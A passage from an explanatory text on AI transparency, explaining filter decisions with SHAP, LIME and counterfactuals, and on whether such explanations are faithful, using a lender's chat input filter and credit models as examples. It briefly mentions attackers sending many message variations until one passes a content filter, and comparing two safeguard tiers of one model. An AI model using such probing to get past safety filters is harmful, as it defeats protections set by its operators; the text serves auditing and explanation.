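Keeping the rules secret is also less effective against attackers than it seems, because an attacker can send hundreds of variations until one passes. An honest customer will probably give up after one or two attempts, so secrecy may do more to confuse customers than to stop attackers.

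### Fuller access for auditors and regulators

One answer is to disclose more to some people than to others. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls this "qualified transparency", in which a trusted body of experts sees everything and has a legal duty to keep it confidential. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case, requiring the company to give the disputed information to an authority or court.

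Söderlund argues that the AI Act effectively adopts qualified transparency. The national authorities that supervise high-risk systems have a right to full access to the documentation providers produce under the Act and to the training and testing data. The authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code. They can demand the code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. Examining documentation and data before source code fits the argument of Kroll and colleagues fairly well.

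For the lender's input filter, it would be sensible to tell the public what the filter should block, its overall error rates, and when it last changed. The lender would also get error rates by language and a warning before each update. Auditors and regulators would get the training examples, the messages near the threshold, and the ability to run the filter themselves. Some companies already produce more than one version of a document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, is public only in redacted form.

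Graded access requires the public to trust the people who see the full version. Söderlund recounts Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigated whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. The agency received a recommendation to sue but closed the investigation and published only a short statement, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had good reasons to stop. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017. A regulator that sees confidential material should therefore publish enough of its findings for others to question them.

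Söderlund also doubts that the national authorities can use their powers fully. They must supervise a very wide range of systems, and the Act relies mainly on providers to assess their own high-risk systems. Even with full access, an inspector has to run a learned model to find out what it does.

The right kind of access can make such tests much more informative. The latest versions of Fable and Mythos are still one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An auditor with access to both could send each the same requests and compare the replies. If Mythos reliably answered a harmless question that Fable refused, the difference would almost certainly come from the safeguards, not the model.

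## Explaining one output by varying the input

When the lender's staff replaced "killing" with "upsetting" and saw the score drop, they explained one output without looking inside the filter. Researchers have turned that kind of experiment into general methods, which treat the model as a closed box and leave its weights alone. They send the model many altered versions of one input and use the scores to work out which parts of the input mattered. The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced afterwards by a method separate from the model. A lender can use these methods even on a rented filter, though most work much better if the supplier returns a score and not just a verdict.

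The best known are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. They can give quite different accounts of the same blocked message.

### Two words and four scores

Suppose the lender switches to a new input filter, which blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. A customer who can't log in asks the chat assistant, "How do I bypass the password page?" The filter scores this 0.95 and blocks it. The staff suspect that "bypass" and "password" raised the score, so they replace one or both with neutral words and test the message again.

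| Message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use the help page? | 0.05 | passed |
| How do I bypass the help page? | 0.15 | passed |
| How do I use the password page? | 0.25 | passed |
| How do I bypass the password page? | 0.95 | blocked |

Together the two words raise the score by 0.90. The simplest way to divide this rise, known as leave-one-out, is to replace each word by itself and record the drop. Replacing "bypass" lowers the score by 0.70, and replacing "password" lowers it by 0.80. These drops add up to 1.50, far more than the 0.90 rise, because leave-one-out counts the part of the rise that requires both words twice. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a starker example, in which two features score 1 together and 0 otherwise, so leave-one-out credits each feature with the whole 1.

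### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of his idea in machine learning to create SHAP. Here the words are the players and the score is the winnings:

1. Start from the message with neutral replacements for all the words under study.
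2. Restore the words one at a time, and credit each with the change in score when it returns.
3. Do this for every possible order, and average each word's credits.

Two words can return in two orders. If "bypass" returns first, the score goes from 0.05 to 0.15, so "bypass" gets 0.10 and "password" gets the other 0.80. If "password" returns first, it gets 0.20 and "bypass" gets 0.70. The averages are 0.40 for "bypass" and 0.50 for "password", which add up to 0.90.

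The general formula is:

share of word i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a set of words that doesn't include word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, and the sum runs over every possible S. The factorial term is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S return before word i.

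A feature attribution explains an output by giving each part of the input a share of it. Shapley's method of dividing the output is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Chen and Guo (2026) set out in *Shapley in Context*. The shares add up to the whole change in the score. Two words that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares. A word that never changes the score gets nothing. If someone adds two models' scores together, each word's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares in the two models.

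Yet the shares explain poorly why the filter blocked this message, because they suggest two separate causes. Anyone who added the 0.50 for "password" to the starting score of 0.05 would conclude that "password" alone is enough for a block, but "password" alone scores 0.25 and passes.

Another filter could give the same four messages 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. In that filter "bypass" always adds 0.40 and "password" always adds 0.50, so their Shapley shares are 0.40 and 0.50, the same as in the lender's filter. But it would block "How do I use the password page?", which the lender's filter would not. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell which filter they came from.

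The difference arises because the two words interact. In the lender's filter, "bypass" alone adds 0.10 and "password" alone adds 0.20, but having both adds a further 0.60. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.60 equally between them. Companies may present such results to customers as percentages. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example from the IAIS, the insurance supervisors' association, in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. In that format, the lender would report 44% for "bypass" and 56% for "password", and its customer could easily think she had to avoid both words.

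Some newer methods report interactions separately. *SPEX* (2025) searches for them by masking different combinations of words, assuming that only a few matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs less computation, found that a method that accounts for interactions picks out features with more influence than those picked by a method that only adds up separate effects.

Shapley values have an advantage over leave-one-out when either word alone is enough to block a message. If a filter scored 0.95 for a message with either word and 0.96 for one with both, replacing one word in the message with both would lower the score by only 0.01, as if neither mattered. Shapley values would assign each word 0.455.

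### Choosing the replacement words

The staff chose "use" and "help" as neutral words. The message with all its replacements is the baseline, and the shares explain only why the actual message scored higher than that baseline. Suppose the staff replace "bypass" with "skip" instead, and the filter gives "How do I skip the help page?" 0.10 and "How do I skip the password page?" 0.65. The shares change a great deal:

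| Baseline message | Baseline score | Share of "bypass" | Share of "password" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I use the help page? | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| How do I skip the help page? | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.85 |
| How do I use the password page? | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The baseline in the bottom row might suit a help desk where most customers ask about passwords. It already contains "password", so that word gets zero. All three calculations are correct, so a company that wanted to play down its filter's reaction to "bypass" could choose the middle one and truthfully report 0.175.

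Chen and Guo think a well-chosen baseline gives dependable results, and their examples are persuasive but limited. They used FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. It gave 0.94 to a sentence about strong earnings and −0.04 to a neutral baseline sentence about a financial statement. "Strong" got a share of 0.95 and "earnings" got 0.05. When they changed "strong" to "stable", the shares became 0.57 for "stable" and 0.34 for "earnings". They infer that "stable" and "earnings" interact, since "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. But they could see this only by comparing two sentences, and a customer usually has just one.

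They also prove that this method never gives a negative share to a word that raises the score in every context. That is reassuring, but it holds for both the 0.40 and the 0.50 above.

Neutral words are hard to find. A common alternative is to fill each gap with words drawn from other texts and average the results. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tried this on the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier had labelled negative. The method usually ranked "plot" and "but" wrongly. One reason is that the replacement words also affect the classifier's output. The classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave 51% to "practice is fun but brief", where "practice" was only meant to fill the gap left by removing "plot".

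A baseline of all zeros is common for data in columns, such as loan applications. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that it can produce strange results because zero can mean anything. An applicant who asks to borrow zero euros, for example, is not a neutral case. If the baseline is the average applicant, any feature on which the customer is average gets a share of zero.

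In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the proof that Shapley's division is unique doesn't settle which version to use, because there are many ways to define a missing feature. One version estimates the score from past cases that share the features already restored. When they applied it to a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten variables, the ignored variables still got shares. With a version like this, the lender could report that a customer's age contributed to her refusal even though its scoring model didn't use age, because age is correlated with something the model did use.

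### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* Its premise is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near one particular input. For a text, it works like this:

1. Delete words at random to make a large number of altered versions.
2. Run the model on each version and record the score.
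3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted scores, with a starting value and a fixed number of points for each word present.
5. Report the words with the most points, up to a limit the user sets.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's score for version z, π(z) is the weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many words. The weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The user has to choose σ, the measure of distance, the number of versions, and the limit on words.

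The width can change the answer considerably, even when the filter and its scores stay the same. If LIME used only the four messages above and weighted them equally, the simple formula would give 0.40 points to "bypass" and 0.50 to "password", with a starting value of −0.10. In a narrower neighbourhood, the original might have a weight of 1, each message with one replacement 0.5, and the message with two replacements 0.1. The formula would then give 0.58 points to "bypass" and 0.68 to "password".

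The error in LIME's simple formula is a useful warning sign. With equal weights, the formula predicts −0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 for messages that scored 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.95. Each prediction is off by 0.15, and −0.10 is an impossible score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful formula of this kind if the model is complicated even close to the input, and note that users can measure the error and show it alongside the explanation. A lender that relied on LIME should do that every time.

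SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses the weights below and no penalty. When k of the n words are present, the weight is (n − 1) / [C(n,k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full message and for the baseline, so the simple formula has to match both scores exactly. This version, KernelSHAP, gives 0.40 and 0.50 for the blocked message.

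Because LIME picks its deletions at random, a second run can highlight different words. Fixing the random seed would make every run agree, but it would only hide the instability. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite its instability, mainly because it is fast and works with any model.

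Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write. Without its two suspicious words, the customer's message becomes "How do I the page?" A filter trained on real messages has probably seen nothing like it, so its score may mean very little. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write fluent replacements while keeping the other words unchanged. In tests on 150 texts, its explanations matched the words that human annotators marked as important 34% to 135% better than LIME's did, depending on the task. This is mostly evidence that the explanations are plausible, since the annotators marked the words that mattered to them rather than the words the classifier used.

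### Counterfactual explanations

SHAP and LIME divide up a score. To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, y′ is the score the person wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The squared part penalises missing the target and the distance penalises changing too much. The computer keeps raising λ, which makes a miss more costly, until x′ is close enough to the target.

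For the blocked message, the target is any score below 0.5, and the distance can be the number of words replaced. The staff could tell the customer, "The filter blocked your message because it contained both 'bypass' and 'password'. It would have passed with 'use' instead of 'bypass', or with 'help' instead of 'password'." Unlike the Shapley shares, this explanation shows that neither word would have caused a block by itself. She can also use it to reword her message, although replacing 'password' with 'help' would change her question to one about the help page, which isn't what she wanted to ask.

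The staff need to name the replacements, because if the customer changed "bypass" to "skip", her message would score 0.65 and the filter would block it again.

Distance is harder to define for a loan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that features are rarely comparable because their numerical scales don't correspond. Suppose the customer whom the lender refused with a score of 571 would have got the loan if she had either lived at her address for 19 more months or borrowed 1,000 euros less. If distance is counted in months and euros, the search would choose the extra months because 19 is much smaller than 1,000.

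Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). If that deviation is 30 months for time at an address and 4,000 euros for loan size, the changes come to 0.63 and 0.25, and the search would choose the smaller loan. The customer might get different advice because of an engineer's decision about units.

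Their own experiment produced some impossible explanations. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Then they asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With a crude measure of the distance between the original and changed inputs, some answers gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. When they restricted race to those two values, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6. Scaling the features properly produced sensible answers. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0.

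For the black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't show that the decision was independent of race, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends. A lender could give every refused customer a true counterfactual about loan size while its model penalised all of them for something else.

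The closest change may not be the most useful. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals because some facts are easier to change than others. Someone who needs 12,000 euros to replace a boiler may prefer to wait 19 months, but will more likely go to another lender.

### The cost of long texts

An exact Shapley calculation scores every combination of the words in a message, so a message of n words takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. At 100 runs a second, a 20-word message would take about three hours and a 40-word message about 350 years.

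In practice, people test only a sample of the possible combinations. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, limits KernelSHAP to 512 combinations, which covers every combination for up to nine words. A 200-word complaint contains 19,900 pairs of words, so 512 runs would be too few to remove each pair separately. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered versions for LIME. On a laptop in 2016, this took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image classifier. Leave-one-out needs far fewer runs, 201 for 200 words.

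Naudot and colleagues tested a compromise that calculates Shapley values only within a small window of neighbouring features and slides the window along. With a window of three words, a 200-word text needs roughly 1,600 runs. But words far apart never share a window, so if "bypass" were in the customer's opening sentence and "password" in her last, they would get 0.70 and 0.80, the same double counting as with leave-one-out.

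Another option is to treat whole sentences as features. Ten sentences need only 1,024 runs, but the customer then learns which sentence caused the problem, not which word. A company that needs many explanations can also train a second network to predict the shares directly, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes. After training, each explanation takes little compute, but it comes from another learned model that somebody has to check.

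Counterfactuals are easy to find if changing one word is enough, but the search quickly becomes much harder if it takes three or four. Wachter and colleagues used a search that relies on gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. A supplier that returns only scores doesn't provide gradients, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

### Use with language models

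These methods are old by AI standards but still in use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that SHAP and measures of feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods among the British financial firms covered by a 2024 survey from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In November 2026, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* applied Shapley values to models that answer questions about images, dividing the credit between the words of the question and parts of the image.

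Methods that vary the input suit learned filters best, because a filter returns a single number. Delaunay tested them on "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Developers use such models to moderate content and screen prompts. One difficulty is that their probabilities are often very close to 0 or 1. If two words each support the same answer, removing one may greatly weaken the model's internal evidence but lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

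A standard remedy is to explain the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which still change noticeably when p is near 1. In that example, they fall from 4.5 to 2.8. Delaunay found no consistent benefit from this on ordinary text. In tests with planted rules, using log-odds was better for detecting that either of two features was enough, but worse for detecting that the model needed both, as it does with "bypass" and "password".

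A chat assistant is a much worse fit because its output is text, so someone has to turn each reply into a number before dividing it into shares. Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, removed symptoms in different combinations, and used a separate model to measure how similar each reply was to the original. The shares therefore explain the similarity score. If that measure rated "we approved your loan" and "we refused your loan" as nearly the same because most of the words match, the score would barely reflect the change in the decision.

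Replies also vary from run to run, so the same combination of symptoms can have two different scores in one calculation, and the shares may not add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by storing and reusing the reply to each combination, but they caution that this can make the model seem more predictable than it is. Models that reason at length before answering increase the computation needed, because they repeat that reasoning for every altered prompt.

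### One output and general behaviour

So far, all three methods have been used to explain a single output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this local explainability and distinguish it from global explainability, which concerns how a model behaves overall.

A word's average effect across many messages can differ sharply from its effect in one message. Suppose 1,000 messages mention "password" and ten of them also contain "bypass". Replacing "password" would lower the score by 0.20 in the 990 messages without "bypass" and by 0.80 in the ten with it, an average of 0.206. An auditor who saw only that average would think "password" had a mild effect, although replacing it would have let ten blocked messages pass.

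Explaining one output can still help uncover a problem that affects many. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one post it had relied on words from the message header, such as "Posting" and "Host". The researchers then checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and that 99% of those were about atheism. An auditor would have to do the same kind of counting to confirm a suspicion that the lender's filter is unfair to people who write imperfect English. Wachter and colleagues agree that large-scale statistics are likely to be better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

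### A ranking against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examines which methods best fit the law. It covers ten that each appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent survey papers. It scores each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether an explanation names only features that mattered, whether it misses any, whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and whether the explanation is short. ChatGPT produced the first scores from instructions, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

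A legal expert who co-wrote the paper decided which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75, and a partial requirement 0.5. The properties fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Each group the provision requires gets a weighted average, and the final score is the average of those. Methods are excluded if they can't give the kind of explanation the law calls for, whether of a single output or of the whole system.

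| Provision | Three highest scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information for deployers and human oversight | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

Anchors looks for a short rule that is enough to produce the output, such as "contains both 'bypass' and 'password'". RuleSHAP combines rules with Shapley values. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows a feature's average effect across many cases. Under the formula for Article 86, RuleSHAP and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, both score 0.67. LIME scores 0.40, the lowest of the nine methods eligible for that article, largely because it is unstable.

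Sovrano and colleagues don't present these scores as proof of compliance, and the scores compare the ten methods only with one another. The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the rankings stayed the same, but they didn't vary the 1-to-5 scores, which involve most of the judgement. The scale is also generous, since a method that completely lacks a property still gets 0.2 for it.

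SHAP's lead under Article 86 depends on two debatable decisions. First, the legal coding doesn't require completeness, meaning that an explanation covers the model's full rationale. SHAP scored only 3 out of 5 for completeness, and a completeness requirement should presumably penalize hiding an interaction. Second, SHAP got full marks both for naming all the features that mattered and for naming no others, but according to the paper, those marks are for exact Shapley values, and approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful. The lender could compute only an approximation for a customer's 200-word complaint. If an approximation earned 3 instead of 5 on both counts, its total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

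## Whether explanations from outside are faithful or merely plausible

Sovrano and colleagues relied on the literature on exact Shapley values when they gave SHAP full marks for identifying the features that mattered. Other researchers have tested SHAP, LIME and similar methods on working models. The methods often did badly, although some of the tests were flawed.

### Why approval is not evidence

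Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing explanations that convince people (plausible) with those that are true to the model (faithful). An explanation can be either without being the other:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A lender tells a customer that her short time at her address lowered her score, and it did. | LIME reports that a classifier labelled a newsgroup post "atheism" because of the word "Posting" in its header, and it did. |
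| Unfaithful | A program trained on reasons written by people produces "irregular income" for a refusal. The scoring model ignored income. | A heat map highlights random punctuation marks that the filter ignored. |

Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst of these. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and wrongly believes the model used that reason. Implausible but faithful explanations can also cause trouble, because a developer might dismiss "Posting" as a glitch in LIME when it reveals a real fault in the classifier.

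Asking people to rate explanations can't settle which ones are faithful. Raters need an explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can only judge whether the explanation resembles the way they would have reasoned. Comparing explanations with the words that human annotators marked as important has the same weakness. It also penalises a faithful explanation of a wrong decision, even though such an explanation ought to look wrong.

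An explanation that helps people make better decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make fewer mistakes because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's outputs.

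### Deleting, scrambling and predicting

Researchers have therefore looked for tests that compare an explanation with the model itself. Each relies on an assumption that can fail.

To check whether an explanation is faithful, a tester can delete the features it ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or keep only those features and see whether the output stays the same. Testing this way assumes that each feature contributes independently. If either of two words is enough to trigger a block, deleting one hardly changes the score, so an explanation that reasonably gives them equal credit would fail. The same explanation would pass if the tester deleted both words, because the score would drop.

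When a tester deletes a word, the filter may also respond to the gap instead of the missing word. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant called Remove and Retrain, in which the tester retrains the model without the supposedly important features. The retrained model is accustomed to the gaps, but it is a different model and may have learned to use another feature in place of the missing one. A lender that rents its filter also can't retrain it.

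Another test is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and explain the same output again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. The test can only rule methods out, because an explanation that changes with the weights may still describe their effect wrongly.

A tester can also use the explanation to predict what the model will do with other inputs. Some explanations are themselves small models, so a computer can count how often they agree with the original. For others, people read the explanation and guess the output. The Shapley shares for the message "How do I bypass the password page?" were 0.40 for "bypass" and 0.50 for "password", on top of a starting score of 0.05. Someone who simply added them up would make these predictions for a filter that blocks at 0.5:

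| Message | Predicted score | Actual score | Predicted result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I use the help page? | 0.05 | 0.05 | passed | passed |
| How do I bypass the help page? | 0.45 | 0.15 | passed | passed |
| How do I use the password page? | 0.55 | 0.25 | blocked | passed |
| How do I bypass the password page? | 0.95 | 0.95 | blocked | blocked |

Three of the four results are right, although two of the scores are far off. The assumption here, that two models with the same outputs reach them in the same way, can be badly wrong. Suppose a scoring model gives lower scores for short address histories and never uses nationality. A second model that used nationality could predict many of its refusals, because recent immigrants nearly always have short address histories. It would agree with the scoring model most of the time but give a false reason for the refusals.

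Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will pass such tests in every case. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and a determined researcher can always find an input where the loss matters. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs, though they leave open how to do this. People could then decide whether the method is faithful enough for their purpose.

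### Heat maps from scrambled networks

In the best-known use of random weights, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They took trained networks, including one that recognises everyday objects in photographs, and randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and redrawing the maps after each step.

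Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Integrated Gradients, a popular method related to SHAP, gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the maps no longer agreed about which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

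In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so a network could only memorise them and would do no better than guessing on new images. The Guided Backpropagation maps for such a network still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the pictures. The maps that changed least also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a learned model. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason to call something a bird, so these maps were plausible for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

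*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result by showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task and the images. If a picture contains one object, a faithful map and an uninformative one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the right object for a trained network and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights. Since a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another, a company that wants to rely on one should test it on its own model and data.

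### When methods disagree

To find out what happens when several methods explain the same output, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing in another.

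The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models trained on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 features each, than about American defendants described by seven. They disagreed most about text. The researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important to a classifier that sorted news sentences by topic, and most pairs of methods put fewer than one word in ten in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they divided pictures into large regions, but two methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is practically none.

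LIME and SHAP can rank the features differently and both be correct, because LIME estimates how the score changes near one input, while SHAP divides up the difference from a baseline. But the lender's customer would want to know which ranking to act on, and the experts had no good way to choose. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for a prediction about a defendant. Their most common reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). People who choose by intuition pick the more plausible explanation, so trying several methods can leave them with a less faithful one than using a single method would.

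Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. This spares users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but the methods can agree and all be wrong.

Experience with explanation tools doesn't seem to protect people from trusting them too much. According to Krishna and colleagues, Harmanpreet Kaur and others found that data scientists did not understand the tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the same work as evidence that even experts put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations.

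### What the mathematics rules out

Better software might fix some of these problems, but certain uses of feature attributions provably can't work in general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. The shares a method assigns to the features must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. If the features don't interact, each one's share must also be the same as if the method considered that feature alone.

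Suppose a score depends only on time at the current address, and a customer scores 571 when the average applicant scores 611. The shares must add up to the difference between the two scores, so time at the address, the only feature, gets a share of −40. Another month at the address could raise her score in one model and lower it in another, even if both models produce these same two scores. The share is −40 in both, so she can't tell from it whether waiting would help.

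The theorem extends this to models with many features. For almost any behaviour near the customer's own data, some model behaves that way and still gives her any chosen share, because its scores for applicants unlike her can offset the difference. Someone who sees only the shares can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at judging whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the feature matters at all near her case.

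This result assumes that the model could have almost any shape, as a neural network can. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which all the common methods give the right answer. The methods might also work better on real networks than on the worst cases in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They then moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change.

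SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which are based only on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The networks were small, so the results may not apply to a bank's scoring model, but a lender should not assume that SHAP will do better there.

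A share of −40 still correctly describes how the score differs from the baseline, but reading it as advice is a mistake. A customer could easily make that mistake if a letter lists her short address history as taking 40 points off her score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In their example, if the model's output never changes too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response to small changes in ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That takes a little over three minutes at 100 runs a second. A lender's staff do the same thing on a small scale when they replace one word in a blocked message and read the new score.

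*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 paper, gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally accurate models rely on them to different degrees. For example, time at an address and time with a bank are correlated, so one lending model may rely more on the first and an equally accurate one more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change whenever the lender retrains and gets a model that relies more on the other feature, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about some of the models. The lender could avoid both problems by declaring a tie, but the ranking would then be incomplete because it wouldn't order the two features.

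Counterfactual explanations also have limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases, beyond what the output already reveals. A counterfactual is uninformative to a customer who knows only that the model is some smooth mathematical function. Even if it is true that she would have got the loan after 24 months at her address, the model could still refuse her at 25. SHAP values are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size. Both kinds of explanation become informative if the recipient also knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree has only a few levels.

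### Rudin's argument for readable models

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender could use a simple model and leave out the separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for this. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In high-stakes decisions, people need to know what the model actually computed.
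2. A separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it.
3. A model that people can read is its own explanation, and a faithful one.
4. For data in columns with meaningful headings, readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
5. Organisations should therefore not use a black box for such a decision when an equally accurate readable model exists.

Rudin bases her claim about faithfulness on the argument that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users don't know when. This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate a whole model, but less so for a statement about one output. "You would have scored 611 after two years at your address" is short, and an inspector can confirm that it is exactly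 true. Rudin rejects counterfactuals partly because the smallest change differs from person to person, and people may know relevant facts that are not in the lender's data.

Rudin's main evidence on accuracy is a comparison with COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules found by a learning algorithm called CORELS, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 130 factors with a 1% error rate for each, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

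COMPAS, though, supports Rudin's complaint about trade secrets better than her claim about machine learning. She notes that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably read it if it were not secret. Her credit example fits the claim about machine learning better. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models did as well on the data as the black boxes.

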